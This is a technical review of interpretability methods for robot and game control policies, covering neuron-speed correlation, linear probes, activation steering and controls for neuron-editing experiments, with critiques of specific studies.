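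Das and colleagues scored features against the velocity components and overall speed, then kept the highest-ranked features to edit in flight at a later stage.

Subtracting the standard deviation also lowers the scores of unrelated features. Taking absolute values gives even these features a positive mean, because chance correlations can't cancel. With ten effective samples per split, that mean would be about 0.27, and the subtraction would typically bring the score down to about 0.07. But the absolute values also hide reversals. A feature with correlations of 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8 is scored as perfectly stable, even though a researcher would not know which way to push it. And if every flight shares a habit, such as slowing down near obstacles, a feature that tracks obstacles will correlate with speed in every split.

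### Linear probes

Correlation examines neurons one at a time. A linear probe predicts the variable from a whole layer at once:

$$\hat y_t = w_1 h_{1,t} + w_2 h_{2,t} + \dots + w_n h_{n,t} + b$$

Here $h_{i,t}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at step $t$. A researcher fits the weights $w$ on one set of recordings and measures the error on another. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2},$$

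which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average.

*SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) probed a policy that makes a simulated humanoid climb stairs without seeing them. The policy receives joint angles, joint speeds and the body's rotation, but not the body's forward or sideways velocity. A probe on the 128 neurons just before the output still predicted the body's velocity in held-out environments, with an $R^2$ of 0.76. It predicted the body's rotation speed less accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.46, even though the policy receives that speed directly.

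Reinforcement learning alone may not have produced this result, because Pan and colleagues also trained the network's shared layers to predict the body's velocity. The policy also receives a commanded velocity and earns reward for following it, so the probe may partly be reading the command. Scoring the probe on moments when the robot fails to follow its command would help to distinguish the commanded velocity from the actual one.

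Probes on much larger models also predict some variables better than others. Buurmeijer, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that probes predicted a robot's position with an $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with one between 0.53 and 0.99. The probes predicted the robot's next action much less well from the same activations, and their scores for actions were about a third lower on a real-world dataset than on a simulated one.

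A probe can have a high $R^2$ even when no single neuron tracks the variable closely. Suppose neuron 1's activation is the robot's speed plus three times the swing of a leg, and neuron 2's activation is the leg swing alone. If speed and leg swing are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, neuron 1 has a correlation of only 0.32 with speed, and neuron 2 has a correlation of zero. A probe that subtracts three times neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives the speed exactly, so its $R^2$ is 1. Its largest weight is on neuron 2, so picking neurons by their probe weights would select the one that doesn't track speed at all.

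Fitting a separate probe to each neuron avoids this mistake. A single-neuron probe's best possible $R^2$ is the square of the neuron's correlation with velocity, so a neuron would need a correlation of about 0.87 to match the $R^2$ of 0.76 that Pan and colleagues got from the whole layer. If the best single neuron has a much lower correlation, the information is spread over several neurons, and overwriting one of them is unlikely to set the speed cleanly.

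### A speed axis across 128 cells

Rush and colleagues found that speed was spread across a population of cells. The recurrent layer of their ANYmal policy has 128 cells, so its state at each step is a point in a 128-dimensional space. They described these points by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them.

The first two components show the loop that the activity traces with each stride, but adding the third did not cleanly stack the loops by speed. Rush and colleagues therefore looked for a better third direction among components 3 to 12. They arranged the stride averages for the seven speeds in a table $X$ with seven rows and ten columns, one column for each component. They then found the list of ten weights $d$, with a total length of 1, that spreads the seven averages as widely as possible:

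$$d^* = \underset{\lVert d\rVert=1}{\mathrm{argmax}}\ \lVert Xd\rVert$$

Along this speed axis, the loops stack like rings on a pole. Movement around a ring corresponds to the stride, and movement along the pole to a change of speed. Rush and colleagues report similar results for sideways walking and turning.

With only seven averages in ten dimensions, some direction will always separate them. A stronger test would be to record the robot at 1.5 metres per second, a speed not used to build the axis, and check whether its loop falls between those for 1.4 and 1.6. The policy also receives the commanded speed, and the robots' measured speeds were on average within 10% of it, so the axis may represent the command rather than the actual speed. Pushing the robot would help distinguish the two, because a push changes the actual speed but not the command.

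When Rush and colleagues retrained the policy from different random weights, individual cells had different patterns of activity, but the structure across all 128 cells was nearly identical. Researchers would therefore have to identify the speed neurons again in each network, though a description of the whole population could still apply.

### Logical rules for a lunar lander

Some neurons respond when a condition is met instead of varying smoothly with a quantity. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such neurons with logical formulas. Their main example is *LunarLander*, a Gymnasium task in which an agent fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The network receives the craft's position, velocity, angle and rotation speed, along with two signals that show whether each leg is touching the ground.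 It has three layers of 64 neurons and estimates the future reward of each possible action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

Jiang and colleagues first cut each continuous variable into four intervals, placing the cuts where the network's estimate of future reward changes most, so that the intervals reflect differences that matter to the task. For vertical velocity, cuts at −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07 separate fast descent from hovering and climbing. Statements such as "height is in the top interval" and "the left leg touches the ground" are then true or false at every moment.

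They also turned each neuron into a true-or-false signal by counting it as active whenever its activation was above zero. The overlap between the set of moments $A$ when the neuron is active and the set $C$ when a formula is true is

$$J = \frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

This is the Jaccard score. Suppose a neuron is active in 1,000 of 10,000 recorded states, a formula is true in 1,200, and both hold in 900. At least one holds in 1,300, so $J$ is 900/1,300, or 0.69. Counting agreements would give 96%, mostly from states where the neuron is inactive and the formula is false. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats the Jaccard score and Pearson correlation as two versions of one procedure, which compares a neuron's activations with the presence of a concept. The Jaccard score doesn't measure how strongly the neuron responds.

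The search for the best formula starts with the simple statements and joins them with *and*, *or* and *not*. After each round it keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap and extends them, up to a length of five.

Neuron 19 has an overlap of 0.984 with the formula "left leg touches *and* right leg touches". It activates at about 7.9 when the craft stands on both legs and switches off at liftoff.

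Neuron 41 scores even higher, at 0.999, but its formula is much less informative. It is true if the craft is in the top height interval, or moves quickly to the right, or has its right leg off the ground while either rotating in the negative direction or moving with a sideways velocity between −0.34 and 0.48. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a detector for "high-energy" states with great height or speed. But this last range includes zero, so the formula is also true for a craft drifting slowly just above the ground, and it covers most of an ordinary flight.

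A high overlap score is easy to reach for a neuron that is nearly always active. If a neuron is active in 95% of states, a formula that is always true scores 0.95. Jiang and colleagues excluded neurons active in fewer than 5% of states. A matching upper limit would be just as useful, as would reporting how much each formula's score improves on that of an always-true formula.

They also moved the craft from the right of the pad to the left. A neuron for "right of the pad" switched off, and the agent fired a different engine. They describe this as causal evidence, but the craft's position feeds every neuron in the network, so the experiment confirms that the neuron tracks position without showing that it caused the change of engine.

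The method works best on small networks. Wider networks solved the task equally well, but their neurons matched formulas less closely. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge being spread over more neurons.

### Separate neurons for separate behaviours

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how specialised the neurons in small policies are in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the robot's state. The tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as "is the thigh angle above −0.3?", and each path through the tests describes one kind of situation. Wang and colleagues treat these paths as the separate factors of behaviour.

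They then calculated three scores. One is the variance of a neuron's activation within a single route, which is low if the neuron responds consistently to the same situation. Another, modularity, is high if each neuron carries information about only one factor. The most useful was the mutual information gap, which is high if one neuron carries much more information about a factor than any other neuron does. Without a correction for overlapping factors, the gap for factor $P$ is

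$$\frac{I(z^{\text{best}};P)-I(z^{\text{next}};P)}{H(P)}.$$

$H(P)$ measures how uncertain it is whether the factor applies, and $I(z;P)$ measures how much a neuron's activation reduces that uncertainty. If a foot is on the ground half the time, the uncertainty is one bit. If the best neuron removes 0.8 bits and the next best removes 0.3, the gap is 0.5. If both remove 0.8, the gap is zero, even though both neurons track the foot well.

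Wang and colleagues compared six architectures on three tasks. The table gives the average gap for three of the architectures. A neural circuit policy is a compact recurrent network based on differential equations. An LSTM is the kind of recurrent layer that Rush and colleagues used in their policy.

| Task | Fully connected | LSTM | Neural circuit policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
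| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Driving from camera images | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The neural circuit policy came first on every task, but its lead on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between training runs. Even its best result was far below 1, so other neurons carry much of the same information. Modularity was above 0.9 for every architecture and barely distinguished them.

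Some neurons had recognisable roles. In a HalfCheetah policy, neuron 7 followed the phases of the gait, while neuron 3 peaked when a foot landed too early or the robot began to flip forward. A neuron like neuron 3 is quiet during normal running, so its correlation with speed over a whole episode could be low even if it always responds to these events.

The scores have a built-in circularity because the factors come from trees fitted to the same neurons being scored. The trees also use only one time step at a time, so they cannot describe a condition such as "has been slowing down for half a second".

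### Choosing a method

| Method | Assumes | Misses | Yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency discrepancy | Matching rhythms indicate a link | Timing and direction | A neuron |
| Pearson correlation | A straight-line relation at a known lag | Conditions and combinations of neurons | A neuron |
| Stability score on sparse features | A real link recurs in every split | Reversals of sign and shared habits | A direction |
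| Linear probe | A weighted sum of activations gives the variable | Which neurons track it individually | A direction |
| Speed axis | Average activity shifts with speed | Changes within a stride | A direction |
| Logical formulas | Neurons act like switches | Strength of response | A rule for each neuron |
| Decision trees with disentanglement scores | One time step describes the situation | Behaviour that unfolds over time | Rules, and a score for the network |

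The edits a researcher can try depend on whether the method finds a neuron, a direction or a rule. They can overwrite a single neuron directly, as in Policy Dissection. A direction involves many neurons, so the natural edit is to add a multiple of it to the whole layer. A rule doesn't give a value to write into the network, but it helps predict when an edit should matter. For example, silencing neuron 19 of the lunar lander should make little difference until both legs are on the ground.

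## Why a neuron that tracks speed may not control it

Frequency matching, correlation and probes all find neurons or directions that track a variable. But a neuron can track speed perfectly and have no effect on it, or have the opposite effect to the one its recording suggests.

### Tracking without driving

The simplest way for a neuron to track speed is to copy it from the observation. The Ant's observation includes the velocity of its torso, so a first-layer neuron whose dominant input weight is on that velocity will follow speed closely. Its effect on the torques depends on its outgoing weights, which may be close to zero, or its effects may cancel in later layers. Training doesn't push the policy to remove such a neuron, because it doesn't lower the reward.

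A neuron's activation and the robot's speed can also share a cause. Suppose a robot receives a commanded speed at every step, and the command also drives one neuron that affects only how high the feet lift. The neuron's activation rises and falls with the robot's speed because the command changes both. Raising the activation would make the robot lift its feet higher, but not necessarily walk faster.

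In a closed loop, a neuron that tracks speed may only be responding to the velocity that earlier torques produced. Some neurons in the human brain also lag behind movement. *Subthalamic Neurons Encode Both Single- and Multi-Limb Movements in Parkinson's Disease Patients* reports on 89 units recorded in a deep brain region of ten patients during surgery. For 38 of them, a linear model based on limb movement explained over 30% of the variation in firing. The best-fitting delays were spread almost evenly from one second before the movement to one second after it, and a neuron that fires a second after a movement can't have started it.

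A neuron can also track speed because it controls something else that usually changes with speed. This may be true of some neurons in the motor cortex. When researchers began to record single neurons there in the 1960s, most assumed that each one expressed a particular property of the movement, such as its direction or velocity, according to *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties*. Many neurons do track the velocity of the hand, but neurons that only activate muscles could produce the same recordings. A muscle pulls less strongly the faster it shortens, so the brain has to activate it more to get the same force during a fast movement.

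To estimate the size of this effect roughly, suppose that the arm behaves like a mass of 1 kilogram and that its muscles lose 10 newtons of force for every metre per second of hand speed. This leaves out the effect of muscle length. A smooth 10-centimetre reach in half a second has a peak speed of about 0.4 metres per second and a peak acceleration of about 2.3 metres per second squared. Accelerating the arm takes up to 2.3 newtons, and making up for the lost force takes up to 3.8. The command to the muscles therefore looks more like speed than acceleration, even though it sets a force. If the same reach takes a quarter of a second, these forces rise to 9.2 and 7.5 newtons, and the command looks more like acceleration. The variable that a neuron appears to track can therefore depend on which movements the researcher recorded.

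### A speed controller with one neuron

An invented cruise controller shows how an edit can go wrong even when the match is perfect. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $u$ the push from its engine and $h$ the activation of its only neuron:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,u_t, \qquad u_t = 1 - h_t, \qquad h_t = v_t.$$

The controller holds the car at a speed of 1. The push is positive when the car is slower than this and negative when it is faster. From a standstill, the car reaches 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20. When hills and wind disturb the car, $h$ still equals $v$ at every step, so the neuron's correlation with speed is 1, its frequency discrepancy is zero and there is no delay between the curves. Under Policy Dissection's sign rule, raising the activation of a neuron in phase with speed should increase speed.

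Overwriting $h$ with 1.5 while the car travels at 1 changes the push to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the speed falls by 0.05 per step. The car stops after 20 steps and rolls backwards if the edit continues. The controller normally produces a high $h$ only when the car is going too fast, and braking is then the correct response.

The reversal follows from the controller's stability. Suppose that $h = av + b$ and that the push is $gh$ plus a constant. The neuron rises with speed if $a$ is positive, and raising the neuron increases the push if $g$ is positive. If the car is too fast by $e$, it will be too fast by $(1 + 0.1ga)e$ one step later. This error shrinks only if $ga$ is negative, so $a$ and $g$ must have opposite signs. In every stable controller of this form, the correlation therefore gives the wrong direction for the edit. Redefining the neuron doesn't help. If $h = 1 - v$ and $u = h$, the correlation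 with speed is −1, but raising the neuron makes the car go faster.

Suppose the original controller also has a second neuron that copies $v$ but has an outgoing weight of zero. Its recording is identical to that of $h$, so every method scores the two equally, but overwriting it does nothing. With three neurons, identical recordings can accompany three different effects of overwriting. For example, if all three copy $v$ and the push is $u = 1 - 2h_1 + h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$, the car behaves exactly as before without edits, but overwriting each neuron has a different effect.

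| Neuron held at 1.5 | Weight in the push | What happens to a car travelling at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | −2 | It slows by 0.1 in the first step, and by more in each later one |
| $h_2$ | 1 | It speeds up and settles at 1.25 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | Nothing |

These neurons cannot be distinguished by recording the unedited car, however long the recording. In larger policies, too, individual neurons' effects can vary, because only their combined response to an error has to be stabilising.

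The sign rule works better for neurons that encode a target speed. Suppose the target $c$ changes during the drive and the push is $c - v$. A neuron that copies $c$ rises shortly before the speed does, and raising its activation makes the car go faster. Correlation is therefore more likely to give the right direction if the speed varied because the target changed, and the wrong one if the policy was correcting for hills and wind.

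The effect also depends on the type of edit. In this controller, overwriting $h$ cuts the feedback and sets the car's acceleration, so holding $h$ at 0.5 makes the speed climb by 0.05 per step without limit. Adding to $h$ leaves the feedback in place and sets the speed, so adding 0.5 makes the car settle at a speed of 0.5.

Feedback can also hide the parts of a system that do control a variable. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller whose output cancels a slowly changing disturbance, much as a throttle compensates for hills. The output directly changes the controlled quantity, yet their correlation over 1,000 simulated seconds was only 0.002. The output's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance affected the output only through the controlled quantity. Better control leaves less variation in the controlled quantity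 for its causes to correlate with. In a car with good cruise control, a search for neurons that correlate with speed could therefore miss a neuron that controls the throttle, while a search for neurons that correlate with slope would find it.

Kennaway also proves that a neuron can set acceleration and be uncorrelated with speed even when speed doesn't oscillate regularly. A smoothly varying quantity has zero correlation with its own rate of change over any period in which it starts and ends at the same value.

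A researcher can still find the sign by trial. Li and colleagues already try several values while they watch the agent, and in the invented car, one trial at 1.5 and another at 0.5 would show the direction of the effect. So I think the method remains a practical way to steer.

If trials determine both the size and the direction of the edit, the recording of neuron activity only helps pick the neuron. It is useful only if neurons that match a variable well drive that variable more often than other neurons would after the same amount of tuning. Li and colleagues write that their driving experiment demonstrates causality as well as correlation. The experiment does show that the neuron affects the car, but not that the frequency match predicts this effect. An edit direction found on a straight road may also fail on a bend, because a neuron's effect on the output of a deeper network depends on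 what the other neurons are doing.

### A choice between two routes

Directions that involve a whole layer can fail in a similar way. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small policy to cross a grid from a start square to a goal. It could take an upper or a lower route, and it took the upper one with probability 0.43. They then tried to make it prefer one route by editing its activations without changing its weights.

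A common approach is to record runs along each route and add the difference between their average activations. At the fork, this difference contains no information. The policy has no memory, so a run that is about to go up and a run that is about to go down have the same activations $h$:

$$h^{+} - h^{-} = h - h = 0.$$

Activations averaged over whole runs differ because the runs pass through different squares after the fork. The difference between these averages gives a direction that encodes where the agent went, and adding it at the fork may not affect which way the agent goes. A single neuron chosen because it is active on the upper route would have the same problem.

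Poupart and colleagues compared this approach with several others. COAST, a method designed for vision-language-action models, keeps activity patterns typical of the wanted runs and suppresses those typical of the unwanted ones. K-Steer trains a classifier to tell the routes apart, then shifts the activations to raise the classifier's score for the wanted route. The table shows how often the policy took the wanted route.

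| Edit | Upper route preferred | Lower route preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random direction | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of averages | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Gradients of the chosen action | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Retraining the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The contrast and classifier methods did about as well as a random direction. K-Steer's classifier can recognise the upper route from the squares along it without containing any information about how the policy chooses a route.

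The successful edit starts from the actions. For runs collected with the policy itself, it averages

$$(G_t - b(o_t))\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

over all the recorded steps. Here $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability of the action taken, and the gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how much its logarithm would change if each neuron's activation rose slightly. The return $G_t$ is high if the run then followed the preferred route, and the baseline $b(o_t)$ reduces random variation.

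At the fork, the two actions have different gradients even though the activations are identical. Suppose the policy gives "up" and "down" the scores $w_{\text{up}} \cdot h$ and $w_{\text{down}} \cdot h$, and turns them into probabilities with a softmax, the standard formula for this. If $p$ is the probability of going up, then

$$\nabla_h \log \pi(\text{up}) = (1-p)(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}}), \qquad \nabla_h \log \pi(\text{down}) = -p\,(w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}}).$$

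If a run that goes up counts as +1 and a run that goes down counts as −1, one run of each adds up to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{down}}$, the direction that favours "up" over "down". In the experiment, one demonstration of each route raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82.

The gradient method edited two hidden layers and the contrast methods edited one, so the comparison was not perfectly even. But the contrast at the fork is zero in every layer. A policy with memory might not have this problem, since its activations could differ before the fork if the runs had different histories.

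Gradients would also show which neuron affects the invented car's push without a trial, because the derivative of the push is −1 with respect to $h$ and zero with respect to the neuron that doesn't feed into it. For a walking robot, the derivative of the torques is not enough, because a torque's effect on speed depends on the body and the ground. Poupart and colleagues account for that effect by weighting each action by what happened afterwards. They caution that a direction's effect on behaviour does not by itself establish what the direction means. A gradient can find a direction that drives a choice without showing what the direction tracks in ordinary runs.

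### Older tests on a chip and on image networks

Neuroscientists often infer what a neuron does from what it responds to. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, as it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. For each transistor, they compared how often it switched on with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of these, and none is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably had a shared cause, with differences between stages of the game affecting both the switching and the brightness.

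Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing some of the others stopped only one game. Each transistor does a small part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games need different operations, so it would be misleading to call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". Regions of the chip also had their own rhythms, much as brain regions do. Jonas and Kording describe the specific frequencies as by-products that reveal little about how information flows, which is a reason for caution about any method that matches frequencies.

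Tuning should be more informative about function in a trained policy than in this chip. The chip runs whatever program it is given, whereas a policy's weights suit one task, and its neurons are only a few layers from the output. Researchers can measure how informative tuning is in a trained network.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it in image classifiers. They calculated each unit's average activation for every class of image and scored its selectivity as

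$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the average over the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network did. If selective units did most of the work, the two rankings would agree. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

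Later studies complicated this result, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe two of them in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Zhou and colleagues found that silencing a selective unit harms recognition of particular classes, though not always the class the unit prefers, and that gains on other classes can hide the loss. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original finding for single units, but when they silenced larger groups of units, selectivity appeared to help. If several units carry the same information, removing one has little effect.

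Leavitt and Morcos avoided this difficulty by adding a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity. They trained 20 networks for each setting. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and almost to zero while lowering accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity made the networks worse. A trained network can therefore classify well with hardly any selective units, although *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs.

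Recordings can still pick out important neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in a small language model have counterparts in a different model. Silencing them damaged the model's predictions much more than silencing random sets of the same size from the same layers.

Those experiments test whether a network needs a neuron. For steering, the evidence favours choosing features by their measured effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored a language model's features on how much they responded to a concept and on how much they made the model produce words related to it. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in early layers mostly responded to concepts, while those in late layers mostly influenced the output. When Arad and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest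 measured effects, the steering score roughly doubled, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping the same number of features at random did not improve it significantly.

In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) studied agents that are closer to control policies. They used reinforcement learning to train recurrent agents to run along a track and stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the agents had to work out their position from their speed, which they received as an input. The two strongest patterns in the network's activity tracked position and also drove behaviour. The agents never stopped when Hawes and Nolan fixed these patterns at values that normally occur far from the zone, and stopped everywhere when the values came from just before or inside it.

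Hawes and Nolan could shift the stopping place predictably by editing fewer than 2% of the neurons if they chose them by their effect on behaviour, but they needed larger groups if they chose them by their contribution to the main patterns of activity. The strength of a pattern was also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. The sixth strongest accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in activity, but holding it fixed cut performance on trials without a cue by 93%.

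### Controls for an editing experiment

If a robot slows down when a researcher overwrites the neuron that best matches speed, that neuron may still not control speed. Almost any strong disturbance might make the robot stumble and slow down. The researcher can check for this by also overwriting random neurons from the same layer with a similar average and range of activation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) similarly pairs each feature of interest in a language model with five random features of similar magnitude, measured at the same positions. The random neurons also need the same tuning, so if the researcher tries ten values for the chosen neuron and keeps the best, they should do the same for each random neuron.

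Editing random neurons for comparison shows whether choosing neurons by how closely they match speed helps at all, and plotting each neuron's effect against its match rank shows how much. If editing the 200th-ranked neuron slows the robot as much as editing the first, the search added nothing. A researcher can test every neuron in simulation, or a sample of them on a real robot, and then calculate the rank correlation between match and effect, as Morcos and colleagues did for selectivity.

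Testing edits of several sizes helps to distinguish controlling the speed from damaging the policy. If a neuron controls speed, a larger edit should usually change the speed more, and an edit in the other direction should reverse the change. Testing only one extreme value can mislead. Arad and colleagues describe a language model feature that responds to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not steer the text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" over and over. Someone who tried only the high setting might have mistaken this for successful steering towards a topic.

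The researcher should also measure every other variable, because a neuron labelled "speed" might slow the robot by making it crouch. To check the labels, the researcher can overwrite each chosen neuron in turn and divide the change in every variable by that variable's normal variation. If the labels are right, each neuron should have its largest effect on the variable it is labelled with. Steering can also affect performance on the whole task, which a researcher would miss by measuring only the targeted behaviour. When Poupart and colleagues steered a simulated football team towards passing, its completed passes rose from 6 to about 30 per match, while its average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4. The results varied so much between matches that the change in goal difference may be chance.

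The result of silencing a neuron depends on the conditions. In the one-neuron car, holding $h$ at its average of 1 changes nothing on a level road. But if a gust then slows the car, it stays slow, because the controller no longer corrects the error. Silencing tests should therefore include pushes, slopes or traffic.

Tests of whether neurons control speed should also include groups of neurons. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing one interpretable unit from a language model barely changed its predictions, but removing the whole direction that carried the same information did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The effect of silencing a group may also differ from the sum of its neurons' individual effects. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares the two for 50 groups of 100 neurons.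 Silencing a whole group made the model worse in 90% of cases, but the individual effects added up to an improvement in all 50. The typical individual effect was too small to measure reliably, so the sum was a poor estimate of the group's effect.

At least some edits should stay within the range the neuron reaches on its own, for example between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its recorded activations. Holding a neuron at −20, as the released driving settings do, may make a useful brake, but we learn little from it about what the neuron does in ordinary driving. A combination of activations can also be unnatural even when each one is normal, so it helps to check the whole pattern. Hawes and Nolan confirmed that activity stayed on its usual paths when they fixed their sixth pattern. By contrast, increasing all the recurrent weights by 10% pushed activity far outside its normal region, and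 the agent earned a reward on only 12.8% of trials.

Finally, Rush and colleagues found that individual cells can change their behaviour when a policy is retrained. The researcher should therefore train several policies from different random weights and repeat the whole procedure on each, including the search for neurons. Repeated episodes with one policy show how reliable an edit is in that policy, but not whether another policy will contain a neuron that works the same way.

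## Overwriting chosen neurons in cars, legged robots and a maze

Li and colleagues tested their chosen neurons by overwriting them in simulated cars and legged robots while people steered. The edits changed how the machines moved, and people used them to get past obstacles that were not in the policies' training. It is unclear how much the choice of neurons contributed to this success, because people made the steering decisions and the researchers tuned the edits by hand.

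### What a key press does

When a person presses a key, such as the one for braking, the program holds one or more neurons at $v = c\rho$ for a preset time or until the next key press. Here $\rho$ gives the direction of the edit and $c$ its strength. One key switches off all edits.

The formula for $\rho$ in the conference version compares the phases of the neuron and the variable at the frequency where they differ most. In another version of the paper, Li and colleagues fix this problem by using the variable's strongest frequency.

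They assume that a fixed activation sets the variable's *rate of change*. If the edit lasts from $t_0$ to $t_1$, the variable $s$ ends at

$$s_{t_1} = s_{t_0} + \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(v)\,dt = s_{t_0} + f(v)\,(t_1 - t_0),$$

where $f$ converts the activation into a rate. Suppose that holding a brake neuron at −20 slows a car by 2 metres per second every second. After three seconds, the car is 6 metres per second slower. Nobody knows $f$ in advance, hence the tuning by hand.

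In this formula, the rate depends only on $v$, not on the robot's posture, the ground or the other neurons. People who steered a four-legged robot in the experiments learned that posture matters a great deal. The robot could roll or flip over if they told it to stop while it was pitching forward down a small slope.

The other neurons also keep responding to the robot's observations and may counteract the edit. The variable can then settle at a new level instead of changing at a constant rate. The speed settled in this way when one neuron of the three-neuron cruise controller was held at 1.5. The height of Cassie, the two-legged robot, probably also settles when it crouches, because the robot would soon be on the ground if its height kept falling at a constant rate.

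### How to make a robot do a backflip

Li and colleagues produce more complicated movements by describing each movement as a change in several variables and overwriting the neuron matched to each variable. The table lists some of these combinations. A1 is a four-legged robot, and Walker and BipedalWalker are simple two-legged robots.

| Robot | Movement | Variables whose neurons they overwrite |
|---|---|---|
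| Cassie | Crouch or stand on tiptoe | Body height |
| Cassie | Jump | Knee torque, forward speed |
| Cassie | Backflip | Body height, pitch, knee force |
| Ant | Spin | Yaw rate |
| Ant | Move sideways | Sideways speed, heading |
| Walker | Hop on one leg | Torque in the other leg |
| BipedalWalker | Front flip | Upward speed, pitch |
| A1 | Stop | Forward speed, pitch |

Some edits include a neuron to cancel a side effect. Braking hard can tip the A1 forward, so the edit for stopping also limits its pitch. In Cassie's backflip, one knee may push harder than the other and make the robot roll. Li and colleagues correct this with a neuron that tracks roll. They also choose when to end the backflip edit, because otherwise Cassie keeps flipping.

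The backflip is striking because Cassie's training rewarded only forward movement. But it has four values to tune, a strength for each of three neurons and a stopping time. Ten settings for each would give 10,000 combinations, and a search that large might also find a flip using other neurons. Li and colleagues do not report what each of the three neurons does alone. The knee-force neuron may contribute most to the flip, since a hard push from both legs gets the robot into the air.

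The flip is also weak evidence of what these neurons do during normal walking, since they may have little effect on the robot's height or pitch when they aren't held at unusual values.

The demonstrations show what a person can do with a good policy, but not how often the method works. For the Ant, Walker and BipedalWalker, Li and colleagues trained five policies each and dissected the best one, which may make the method look more reliable than it is. They also trained the front-flipping BipedalWalker with larger torques so that it could jump higher.

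### Driving in heavier traffic

The driving test provides the best numbers. Li and colleagues trained policies in MetaDrive on 50 maps with about two other cars each and no obstacles, and tested them on 20 new maps with about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers helped the policies, either by pressing keys that overwrote neurons or by taking over the steering and throttle.

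A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination. Collisions do not end the drive, but each step in contact with a vehicle, an obstacle or the pavement adds 1 to its cost. The researchers also counted the steps in which a person pressed a key or operated the controls. In the table, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic) are training algorithms.

| Driver | Steps of human input per drive | Cost | Success |
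|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 405.57 | 0.47 | 95% |
| PPO alone | None | 3.37 | 75% |
| PPO with direct takeover | 30.58 | 0.32 | 92% |
| PPO with neuron editing | 2.55 | 0.05 | 95% |
| SAC alone | None | 5.75 | 75% |
| SAC with direct takeover | 26.52 | 0.42 | 90% |
| SAC with neuron editing | 2.85 | 0.80 | 95% |
| PPO with ReLU neurons, neuron editing | 4.65 | 0.35 | 88% |
| PPO with six layers, neuron editing | 4.88 | 0.48 | 90% |

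With neuron editing, the PPO policy's success rate rose from 75% to 95%, and its average cost fell from 3.37 to 0.05, which is about one step of contact in every 20 drives.

Much of this gain comes from human judgement. The people could see a broken-down vehicle ahead and decide to slow down or change lanes, which the policy had never had to learn. They also succeeded 95% of the time when driving by themselves, so editing didn't improve on the success rate people already achieved. It did lower the PPO policy's cost, and it left the person with much less to do.

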